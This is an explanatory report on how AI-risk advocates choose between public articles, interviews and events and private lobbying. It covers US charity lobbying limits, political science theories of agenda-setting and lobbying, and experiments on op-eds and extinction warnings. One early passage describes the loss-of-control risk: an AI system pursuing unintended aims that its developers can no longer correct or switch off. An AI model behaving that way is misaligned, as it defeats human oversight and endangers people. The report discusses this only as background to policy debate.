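# Public advocacy on AI risk: articles, interviews and events, and how they compare with private lobbying

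## What thought leadership on AI risk is, and where lobbying begins

Public advocacy on AI risk is the attempt to influence what governments do about advanced artificial intelligence by addressing people outside government, such as newspaper readers, podcast listeners, and people who sign open letters or come to public meetings. The usual alternative is private lobbying, in which the same scientists, executives and campaigners speak or write to officials and their staff out of public view. Most organisations in the field do some of both, though the private route came first. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a movement that historically worked behind the scenes, from jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, and only recently took up protests, hunger strikes and other visible campaigning.

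AI risk here means the risk of very large harm from advanced AI systems. People could use a capable system to cause such harm deliberately, for example by building a biological weapon. Developers could also lose human control of a system if it pursues aims they did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Some researchers think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, regard the fear as misplaced. Copyright, jobs, data privacy and data centres' water use are separate issues, although advocates disagree about how separate to keep them. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that the various groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, expected such an alliance to fill up with passionate people who misunderstand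 the problem.

### The terms

Thought leadership is publishing and speaking under one's own name so that others adopt one's account of a problem and its remedy. An article that many people read but nobody repeats has therefore failed as thought leadership. Success is hard to measure because it can leave almost no evidence. For example, a senator's aide might put an article's description of the problem into a memo a year later, having forgotten where it came from.

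Public intellectuals are people with standing in a field who address a general audience on matters of public concern. They may have no remedy to offer and no organisation to speak for. A policy organisation exists to influence government decisions, whether it is a think tank, a campaign group or a research institute.

In this report, private lobbying means speaking or writing to officials out of public view, whether or not the law counts it as lobbying. For example, an American charity can privately urge a regulator to write stricter rules without any of that work counting as lobbying for tax purposes.

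### Who does the speaking

Independent scientists have the strongest claim to be public intellectuals in the ordinary sense. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his standing comes from research he did before he began to warn about its consequences. Authors reach people by arguing at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, has no university post, so his readers have to judge the argument largely on its own.

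Heads of AI companies know what their systems can do, but they also have something to sell. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publishes long essays about the dangers of the technology his company develops, and readers can take them as candour or as an attempt to shape the rules that will bind his competitors. Former employees have some of the same inside knowledge but no longer have a product to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Think-tank staff are usually less famous, but they know how a committee works and what it can enact. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, has testified before Congress. Campaign groups have their own organisers, such as Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most advanced systems. He came from environmental policy and told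 Transformer that campaigners should not let industry "set the narrative".

### The article, the interview and the event

Suppose a charity in Washington worries that AI companies aren't disclosing dangerous failures. It first has to turn this worry into one request that somebody in government can grant, such as a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency. Then it needs a spokesperson. A former employee who saw an unreported failure will probably be more useful than the charity's director, provided the staff have checked her past statements, her shareholdings and any promises she made to her old employer. She and the charity also have to agree on how far she speaks for herself, because a scientist or engineer who reads out an organisation's text is no longer much of an independent witness.

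An article's author chooses a publication for its readers and looks for news to tie the argument to, such as a hearing or an accident. A newspaper opinion piece often runs to 700 or 800 words, which leaves room for one argument and one request. Staff check the facts, and the author sends the draft to an opinion editor with a few lines on who she is and why the piece matters this week. She usually submits to one paper at a time and tries the next if the first declines. The editor may cut the text and normally writes the headline, so the author does not control everything that readers see.

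She controls still less in an interview. Before accepting, the staff find out whether it is live or recorded, how long it will last, who else is on the programme and how much the interviewer knows. With a print journalist, they agree beforehand whether he may quote her by name, describe her only as a former employee, or publish nothing from the conversation. She prepares her request in a sentence or two that would still make sense as a short clip, and a colleague rehearses unfriendly questions with her, such as why anybody should believe a forecast and who funds the charity.

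Organising an event starts with choosing the guests and format. A debate against a serious opponent gives undecided people a reason to come and reporters something to report. A panel whose members agree is easier to arrange, but people are more likely to ignore it. The charity can also hold a closed discussion under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so officials can ask basic questions without embarrassment. Such a meeting belongs with private lobbying, even though it has guests and a chairman like any other event.

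Articles and recordings don't reach the right official by themselves, so the charity's staff send them to aides on the relevant committee with a one-page summary, ask for a meeting, and offer the speaker as a witness. The public work then serves as an introduction to the private work, and the charity's lawyer will want to check exactly what the article said, because sending it to aides may count as lobbying.

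### Education and lobbying in US tax law

Many American policy organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. The general rule of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is that a charity can keep this status only if attempts to influence legislation are not a substantial part of its activities. A charity attempts to influence legislation if it contacts legislators about a measure, urges the public to contact them, or advocates a measure's adoption or rejection. Educational meetings and materials on public policy do not count. Pressure on executive, judicial or administrative bodies over their own decisions does not count either, which excludes much advocacy on AI because much AI policy consists of executive orders and agency rules.

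The law distinguishes between direct and grassroots lobbying. The IRS defines direct lobbying as communication with legislators or their employees, or with other officials who help formulate legislation if the principal purpose is to influence that legislation. Grassroots lobbying is an attempt to influence legislation by affecting the opinions of the general public. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives the details for charities that choose the spending test described below. A message to a legislator is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it does both and also encourages its readers to act.

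Encouragement means telling readers to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's address or telephone number, supplying a petition or postcard, or identifying legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed to it, as undecided, as the reader's own representative or as members of the committee considering it. Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has yet introduced, so a charity's own draft bill counts. A treaty that needs the Senate's approval counts once the President's representative begins to negotiate it.

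The most useful exception is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Despite the name, the work may come down firmly on one side and may recommend a pending bill. The eCFR text requires that it give a full and fair enough account of the facts for readers to form their own opinion, that it be distributed beyond people who already agree, and that it not directly ask readers to contact officials. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the exception to nonprofits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". Technical advice to a committee is also exempt if the committee asked for it in writing. A charity that submits testimony on a bill on its own initiative is lobbying directly, and press reports of that testimony do not turn it into grassroots lobbying.

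### What a charity may spend

How much is "substantial"? A charity can avoid the question by filing a form to make what lawyers call the 501(h) election, after which only its spending matters. The schedule in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 of spending on the charity's exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on those purposes:

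$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

The lobbying limit is calculated on a base that leaves out the costs of a separate fundraising unit, so a charity with a total budget of $2 million may have a limit somewhat below $250,000. A charity with the full $250,000 allowance could spend all of it on talking to legislators, but section 4911 of the *Internal Revenue Code* allows only a quarter of it, $62,500, to go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

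Suppose it spends $100,000 on each. The total is within the limit, but the grassroots part is $37,500 over, and the charity owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $9,375. A charity also loses its exemption if it normally spends more than 150 percent of either limit, which the tax authority generally judges over four years (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service). For grassroots lobbying, that threshold is $93,750, so spending $100,000 every year would exceed it.

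### One article in several versions

A few changes can determine whether the incident-reporting article counts as lobbying. The table applies to a charity that has made the 501(h) election and pays for the article.

| What the article contains, or what the charity does with it | Legal category |
|---|---|
| It argues that serious AI failures go unreported, and mentions no bill or legislative proposal | Not lobbying |
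| It also names a pending reporting bill and recommends that Congress pass it | Not lobbying |
| It also names two senators as undecided, without asking readers to do anything | Grassroots lobbying, unless the article qualifies as nonpartisan analysis |
| It names the bill, supports it and asks readers to call their senator | Grassroots lobbying, however balanced the rest may be |
| Staff send the version that recommends the bill to a senator's office | Direct lobbying, unless the article qualifies as nonpartisan analysis |

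An article that praises a bill to a million readers uses none of the charity's lobbying allowance (second row), while the same words in an email to one Senate aide may use some. If the article took $4,000 of staff time, the version with "call your senator" would use only about 6 percent of the grassroots allowance. Advertising and mass mailings are much more likely to exhaust it.

An article's later use can also change its category. If the charity mails supporters an article that takes a view on a bill, with a letter asking them to write to Congress, the cost of preparing the article can become grassroots lobbying spending, but only the part the charity paid in the six months before the mailing. In the eCFR's example, a report went to 50 people and then, two months later, to 10,000 with such a letter, and the costs of both the report and the letter count. Distributing the article widely without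 the request, before the mailing or at the same time, keeps the cost of preparing it from being reclassified. In the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, paid advertisements can be presumed to be lobbying even without a call to action.

### Charities outside the election, and 501(c)(4) groups

Most charities have not made the election. Chung cites a 2012 law article that put the share at under 2 percent of those eligible, though that figure is old. The others are subject to the older "substantial part" test, under which the IRS weighs all the circumstances, including the time of both volunteers and paid staff. According to Tax Notes, the expenditure test does not limit unpaid work by genuine volunteers. The older test is also vaguer about content. In a 1972 case that Chung describes, a federal appeals court treated articles that urged the public to react to general policy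 positions as lobbying, even though they named no legislation. Charities under the older test therefore cannot safely rely on the first row of the table, and one that plans to publish a lot about AI policy has good reason to elect. Private foundations cannot elect, and they must generally pay a 20 percent tax on their lobbying spending.

An organisation that mainly wants to change the law can organise under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare organisations. According to the IRS, such a group may make lobbying its primary activity and may do some election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. Its donors generally cannot deduct their donations. Many advocates therefore run two organisations, a charity for research and education and a sister organisation for lobbying, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. They need to set up the second organisation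 early, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4) group. None of these limits apply to individuals who speak for themselves or to companies such as Anthropic, because they are not charities.

### Britain and the European Union

British charity law has no comparable formula. A charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law, and include a call to action, if the change would further its charitable purposes. However, political activity cannot be its only continuing activity, and it may not support a political party. Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who approach ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so a think tank's own employee can write to a minister without registering.

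The European Union leaves the tax status of charities to its member states and relies on disclosure. The 2021 agreement behind its Transparency Register covers meetings with officials, events, communication campaigns, position papers and open letters intended to influence EU policy. An article campaign that names no bill and asks nothing of its readers can therefore be a registrable activity in the EU, even though an American charity would not have to count it as lobbying. The EU does not limit how much an organisation spends on such activities.

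## Why an organisation would speak in public or in private: the theory

Within the limits of tax law, the charity that wants AI companies to report serious incidents can work in public, in private or both. Political scientists have several theories relevant to which would do more good. They developed these theories by studying issues such as clean air and company takeovers, and the theories do not all lead to the same answer.

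### Widening the conflict

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that a conflict between two people changes as soon as a third joins it, whatever the third person does. People who expect to win among the existing participants therefore try to keep everyone else out, which Schattschneider called the privatisation of conflict. The losers try to "socialise" the conflict by bringing more people in.

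Suppose a committee's staff are drafting a reporting rule with the help of three AI companies, and a charity's objections have no effect. The charity has little to lose by publishing them, since the people already involved will decide against it anyway. The companies would prefer that nobody wrote about the draft. If the staff were already inclined to adopt the charity's own text, the charity, rather than the companies, would have a reason to keep quiet.

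Widening a conflict is risky because the newcomers may want to fight about something else. Schattschneider thought that intense conflicts displace weaker ones, and that the greatest hazard to any cause was a larger and perhaps irrelevant quarrel that drew away the public's attention and loyalty. A campaign about losing control of AI could turn into a fight about jobs, China or the President. Schattschneider offered his theory as a way of looking at politics and said that nobody could prove it, so it gives an advocate reasons to consider but no evidence of how often they apply.

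*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) applies a related idea to the rules for hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. Takeovers can cost many people their jobs, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules, so parties and legislatures largely leave organised managers to write them. The managers' main tools were their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and campaign donations mattered much less. Culpepper summed up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much weight an issue carries compared with others. Technical rules on AI seem well suited to quiet politics, since few legislators can check what an AI company's engineers tell them.

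Public attention gives the weaker side only a chance of winning. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes Swiss referendums on inheritance tax and executive pay, in which business was united and the public was paying attention. Business associations defeated the inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms, but they lost on executive pay. Companies are also not the only groups that benefit from quiet politics, since unions in Denmark have done well from it. Culpepper also thinks that public attention disciplines governments less well when people no longer get the same news. A campaign about an AI incident would then reach only the people whose news had covered it.

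### What a campaign tells a lawmaker

A lawmaker can learn from a poll that most voters want rules on AI, but it is much harder to learn whether any of them will have the issue in mind when they vote. *Outside Lobbying* (Kollman, 1998) builds its theory on this difference between an issue's popularity and its salience. Outside lobbying means appealing to the public in order to influence officials, and it is useful to lawmakers because it signals how much constituents care. The signal is informative because an organisation can fill a hall or a senator's inbox more easily when people are already worried.

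To test the theory, Kollman interviewed the leaders of more than 60 interest groups about their tactics and positions, which he compared with opinion polls. Groups that broadly agreed with the public did more outside lobbying than the rest. This fits the theory that campaigns reveal support, since an unpopular group has little to reveal. However, popular groups may also campaign more because campaigning brings them members, which is how earlier political scientists had explained public appeals. The correlation does not show how much each motive matters, and most AI policy organisations probably have both.

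McKissick, in a review of *Outside Lobbying*, pointed out, as Kollman himself had acknowledged, that the formal model treats salience as given, although a campaign may change it and may have no other purpose. A senator who reads an open letter on AI risk from several hundred scientists learns what scientists think, but almost nothing about her voters. If the letter makes more voters worried, she still has to guess whether they will stay worried until the next election.

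### Helping legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their aim is to persuade people or buy votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) explained it by assuming that a legislator supports more causes than her staff have time for. A lobbyist gives her policy analysis, information about how colleagues are likely to vote, and labour. This help lets her do more for causes she already supports, without changing her opinions.

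The choice of legislator matters because offices differ in how much of their time they give to AI. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and gives 10 of them to AI. A charity hands over a finished briefing that saves the office 10 hours. If the office keeps dividing its effort in the same proportions, it now does 110 hours' worth of work, of which 11 are on AI, so the briefing adds only one hour of work on AI. In an office that gave half its time to AI, it would have added five. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is usually closer to a matching grant, in which the office can use the help only by contributing effort of its own. For example, the charity offers an idea for an amendment, and the senator tells an aide to drop something else and work on it.

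This implies that lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest and most effective allies, such as sympathetic committee chairs, while ignoring opponents and seldom approaching the undecided. It also implies that a group with no money for campaigns and no large membership, such as a think tank with a few good engineers, can get access if it knows something useful. Hall and Deardorff cite earlier research finding that citizen groups' reports tend to get more favourable press coverage than those of companies. A group's public reputation can then help it when it lobbies in private.

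They do accept that a legislator can be persuaded when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is uncertain, but they doubt that all three conditions often hold together. Weak preferences may be more common on AI than on older issues, because many legislators have only recently had to think about it. But the second condition still isn't met when a committee settles a clause behind closed doors.

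In this theory, public campaigns can also change how hard legislators work on an issue, as well as how they vote. Hall and Deardorff imagine a lung charity that makes parents more concerned about air pollution. A legislator who already favours clean air votes as before but works harder for it. A firm opponent also votes as before, but becomes less active so that parents cannot trace the harm to him. Only a legislator near the middle might change sides. A researcher who looked only at votes would miss two of these three effects, and the same problem arises with AI bills. Hall and Deardorff offer these as hypotheses that fit earlier findings on lobbying, and leave most of the testing to others.

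### Waiting for the moment

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is mainly about timing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write in *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research* that his framework applies where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon separated three streams of activity. In the problem stream, people try to get a condition recognised as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can join the three streams.

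Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a solution often has to exist before anyone in power is looking for it, because attention tends to move to another problem before officials can consider the options from scratch. Most windows close with no major change. An organisation that publishes alarming articles but has no draft bill may therefore waste the attention it wins, and one that has an excellent bill ready may still wait years for a window. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) distinguishes visible policy entrepreneurs, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. On Kingdon's account, a cause needs both visible and hidden work, so an organisation has to decide when to do each.

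Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs "surfers waiting for the big wave". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* points out that this image suggests their surroundings matter more than what they do. If Congress passed a reporting law after a serious AI accident, advocates who had written articles on reporting would be tempted to claim credit, though the accident might have been enough. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, also complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's flexible concepts superficially. It is easy to find a window once a law has passed, and few people write up the occasions when all three streams seemed to meet and nothing happened.

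### Who is speaking

The same warning can have different effects depending on who gives it. The sociologist Patrick Baert treats an article or speech as a way for intellectuals to position both themselves and others. When Yoshua Bengio warns about a technology he helped to create, he appears as an expert speaking against his own field's interest, and colleagues who disagree may come to look complacent. A campaigner using the same words would not have this effect.

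Baert and Morgan (2017), in *A performative framework for the study of intellectuals*, added script and staging, which are roughly what the speaker performs and the setting for it. They applied both ideas to a public performance by Jean-Paul Sartre. In an earlier conference paper, Baert and Morgan (2014) proposed that positioning affects how much recognition intellectuals get and how far their ideas spread. An organisation also makes a choice about positioning when it picks a spokesperson, though the size of the effect cannot be measured from a few well-chosen cases.

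Baert wants to study effects and leave aside intentions. A reader taking this approach to Dario Amodei's essays would ask how they change people's view of Anthropic and its competitors before asking whether he is sincere. Susen criticises this focus on effects, and the criticism has force for policy work. An official deciding whether to rely on private advice wants to know the adviser's motives, because they help predict what the adviser will do next year. According to LSE Review of Books (2018), Susen also objects that the theory ignores class, language, gender, age and race, which help determine who is recognised as an intellectual. Audiences might therefore ignore a charity's witness because of her class or age, for example, even if she is the right person to speak.

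### A small model of one vote

A simple model makes some of these disagreements easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A lawmaker backs a measure if

b + s·v > c

Here b is the lawmaker's own view of its merits, s is the salience of the issue, v is the balance of voter opinion (positive if more voters are in favour than against), and c is the cost opponents can impose.

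| Situation | b | s | v | c | b + s·v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Fails |
| A public campaign doubles salience | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Passes |
| A private briefing improves the lawmaker's view | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Passes |
| The campaign also stirs up opponents | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Fails |
| The same campaign, with voters against the measure | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 | Fails |

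The public campaign and the private briefing can both work from the same starting point. The campaign has to raise salience above (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.75, which is less than double its starting level. The briefing has to raise b by more than 0.1.

The model multiplies public opinion by salience, so a change in one has little effect when the other is close to zero. At s = 0.1, raising public opinion from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the lawmaker's total. This illustrates Kollman's distinction, since voters may agree overwhelmingly with a measure and still give a politician no reason to act. When v is negative, greater salience lowers the total. With v = −0.2, doubling salience reduces the total from 0.10 to 0.00, so an organisation with an unpopular proposal does better to talk to officials privately.

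The briefing's effect does not depend on s, but it has to be repeated in every office, while a national campaign raises salience for many lawmakers at once. The briefing will usually take fewer resources when the target is one undecided committee chair, but it may not when the target is a hundred legislators. The model has no term for effort, so it cannot represent Hall and Deardorff's ally, who was always going to vote yes but works harder after being lobbied. It also treats the two routes as separate, although an article may get the charity its meeting.

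### Extreme demands

The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can hold in public without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s to explain what think tanks are for. In the model, a measure outside the window has a very high c, and no private briefing is likely to overcome it. An advocate can argue for the measure in public until it sounds ordinary, and politicians who privately agreed with it can then support it without being dismissed as extreme. Someone who wants an international halt to advanced AI could reasonably publish books and articles for years before asking any senator for a vote.

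People usually locate the window by looking at what politicians say, which makes explanations based on it circular. If senators begin to endorse a licensing system for AI, commentators conclude that the window has moved, then give that movement as the reason for the endorsements. A researcher could avoid this by asking voters, before and after an advocacy campaign, which positions would make them reject a candidate. Even if the answers changed, the cause might be a new product or an accident rather than the campaign.

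A related idea is the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members help or hurt its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the term in the 1980s in work on the American civil rights movement. A law on incident reports looks modest next to PauseAI US's demand for a halt, so a lawmaker under pressure from both radicals and moderates may offer the moderates a meeting. But the effect can also be negative, because voters may decide that everyone who worries about AI wants to shut the industry down, and moderates then lose support over demands they never made.

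The strongest objection to using the idea as a guide is that, because the flank can either help or hurt moderates, the idea fits whether they gain or lose. It is useful only if somebody specifies beforehand which conditions produce which result, for example whether the public can tell the groups apart. In the model, the flank may lower or raise c for the moderate measure, and theory alone is not enough to tell which.

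### Five trade-offs

The choice between public and private work involves several trade-offs, including one between reach and precision. A newspaper article can draw attention to AI risk in many districts, but readers may remember only that AI is dangerous, and a legislator can satisfy them with a weak law. In a meeting, the charity can explain why the bill should define a "serious incident" in a particular way. Experiments can show whether articles change readers' views on the specific policy or only make them more worried in general.

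Speaking candidly may reduce an advocate's access to officials. A scientist who accuses a company of endangering the public may get fewer invitations from officials who work closely with it, and she may start to soften what she says to keep being invited. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that this loss of access is smaller than it looks. Opponents would have given her little access anyway, and allies use a group's past testimony, reports and press releases to judge whether it shares their aims. If the theory is right, she should lose meetings mainly with undecided officials.

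Publishing an argument also exposes it to correction, because opponents learn of it and better-informed people can point out mistakes. An aide who hears the argument in private may hear no reply, particularly if each side talks mostly to its own allies. Privacy protects a sound proposal from misrepresentation, but it also shields a bad forecast from criticism. Forecasts about AI are uncertain enough that an honest organisation should want to hear the objections.

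An organisation can lose its private access at an election, when a friendly minister leaves office and it has to start again with a successor who doesn't know it. Public opinion survives a change of government, but voters may stop paying attention to an issue even if they still agree with the advocate. How long a change in opinion lasts, and whether a policy won through private contacts outlives the government that adopted it, are empirical questions.

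The last trade-off concerns partisan division. Suppose a bill needs the votes of two lawmakers from different parties. Both have b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and v is 0.4 among each lawmaker's voters. A campaign that raises s to 1 gives each lawmaker a total of 0.60, and the bill passes. Now suppose the campaign also makes AI a party issue, so that v rises to 0.9 among one lawmaker's voters and falls to −0.1 among the other's. Average opinion is still 0.4, but the totals are 1.10 and 0.10, and the bill fails.

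A party that can pass laws alone may not mind this damage, at least until it loses its majority. For everyone else, the damage can outlast the campaign. If salience later falls back to 0.5 and the charity gives the second lawmaker the briefing that would have been enough before the campaign, the total is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, and the lawmaker still says no.

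## Experiments on what articles and written warnings do to readers

All of these theories assume that a public campaign can change what people think. Researchers can test this by giving a text to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't given it. They call the average difference the treatment effect. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read about AI risk are probably already more worried about it.

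### Five newspaper op-eds

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five opinion pieces from national publications such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The pieces, none of which was about AI, argued for libertarian positions: that users should pay for railways through fees, that politicians bully scientists who doubt climate alarm, that the United States should have a flat income tax, that veterans should get vouchers for private health care, and that Wall Street does useful work.

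The researchers recruited 3,571 members of the public on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one op-ed or none, answered the same questions on all five subjects, and answered them again 10 and 30 days later. The researchers also emailed 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, academics, bankers and other people they counted as elites, and 2,181 of them (about 7 percent) took part. The original article's text gives this number as 2,169. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a note on Coppock's website, corrects this and nine other errors, none of which affects the conclusions.

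The table gives the immediate effect of each op-ed on the main question about its own subject, in points on a 7-point scale.

| Op-ed | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Climate | 0.43 | Not tested |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The corrected averages are 0.68 points for the public and 0.42 for elites, so the article's summary figure of about half a point is fair. A half-point average shift is equivalent to half of readers moving one step along the scale, such as from neutral to slightly in favour, and the rest staying put. On a broader measure that combines several questions per subject, the corrected averages are 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for elites (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually vary).

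The op-eds had almost no effect on views about subjects they did not discuss, so an article on incident reporting would probably do little for other AI laws, such as limits on chip exports, unless it argued for them too. In the public sample, both Republicans and Democrats moved toward the op-eds' positions, by an average of 0.88 and 0.58 points respectively. This suggests that public campaigns need not divide voters by party, although participants did not hear a party leader attack the op-eds.

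After 10 days, about half of the effect remained. Among the public, it was about the same size after 30 days, though Coppock and colleagues had expected it to keep shrinking. They suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that soon wears off, and also gives readers information that they keep. Only 69 percent of the public sample was still answering at 30 days, though the op-eds do not seem to have affected who dropped out. The researchers did not follow elites beyond 10 days.

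### What it costs to change a mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what an op-ed costs for each person it persuades:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed / (number of readers × share who change their minds)

The most optimistic case assumes 400,000 readers, a 20 percent success rate and a cost of $5,000, the low end of the going rate for ghost-writing and placing an op-ed. A more cautious case assumes 200,000 readers, a 10 percent success rate and a cost of $50,000, roughly the price of a New York Times advertisement the same size as an op-ed.

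$5,000 / (400,000 × 0.20) = $0.06

$50,000 / (200,000 × 0.10) = $2.50

The researchers consider anything between 50 cents and $3 per mind changed reasonable. That is very cheap, but it depends on some rough guesses. To estimate readership, they assumed that one in four readers of the opinion pages reads a given op-ed. "Mind changed" is also a slightly artificial measure, since they never asked people whether they agreed with the author. They used the midpoint of the control group's answers as a cutoff, which they had not specified in advance, and counted how many more readers ended up on the author's side of it. The 20 percent also comes from answers given immediately after reading, and if half of the effect fades, the cautious 10 percent is the better guide to what remains.

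An op-ed can change minds cheaply and still barely move public opinion. Even a very successful one reaches about 0.2 percent of American adults, so if it persuades a tenth of its readers, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points, or one adult in 5,000. A charity that wants a reporting law may care more about persuading a few dozen committee aides, and for that the study's result for elites is more useful. But the elites in the study were the small minority willing to fill in a political survey without pay, and they may be more open to argument than their colleagues.

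Emily Ekins and David Kirby worked for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote four of the five op-eds. Cato also paid the participants from the general public. The researchers registered most of their analyses in advance, and Cato agreed that they could publish whatever they found. These are good safeguards against burying a bad result, but they do less to prevent bias in the choice of op-eds and questions. Still, the effects are large enough that such bias is unlikely to explain all of them.

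A bigger problem is that participants were assigned the text and spent two to four minutes on it, whereas a newspaper reader can skip an article because the headline is dull or the author annoying. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound for this reason. They cite a 2013 study by Jerit and colleagues, which found large effects of newspaper stories on some attitudes in the laboratory but a significant effect on only one of 17 outcomes in the field. Field studies of this kind may have been too small to detect modest effects, since many people who receive a newspaper do not read it. But those non-readers also reduce the effect an advocate can expect from an article.

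### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics of public warnings about AI accept that the warnings persuade people, but fear that readers who start to worry about extinction may stop worrying about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in Nature made this complaint: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical future systems than the ones they sell.

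*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content more than in tone.

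Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, which should be negative if the distraction objection is right.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
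|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some results would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the rise of 0.18 is the only clearly significant result, but the fall of 0.42 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.051. The fall matters because it means that people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the second, did not reproduce the fall. Its p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a true effect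 of −0.42 is unlikely.

The distraction objection therefore looks weak as a claim about readers. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Emma Hoes's wording in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more cautious than the article's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Participants also read only five headlines, and years of coverage could have an effect that a single survey cannot detect.

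The objection is harder to dismiss when applied to institutions. People can worry about both extinction and misinformation, but a committee that holds a hearing on one has one fewer day for the other. Research budgets and front pages are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Zurich result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

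To show that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms, someone would have to find a hearing or grant that present harms lost because of it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one common account of how the distraction happens, in which such talk inflates investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people worry. However, the paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms. It also suggests that a warning could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly plays down present harms, all of which an advocate can avoid.

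### Do extinction warnings mobilise anyone?

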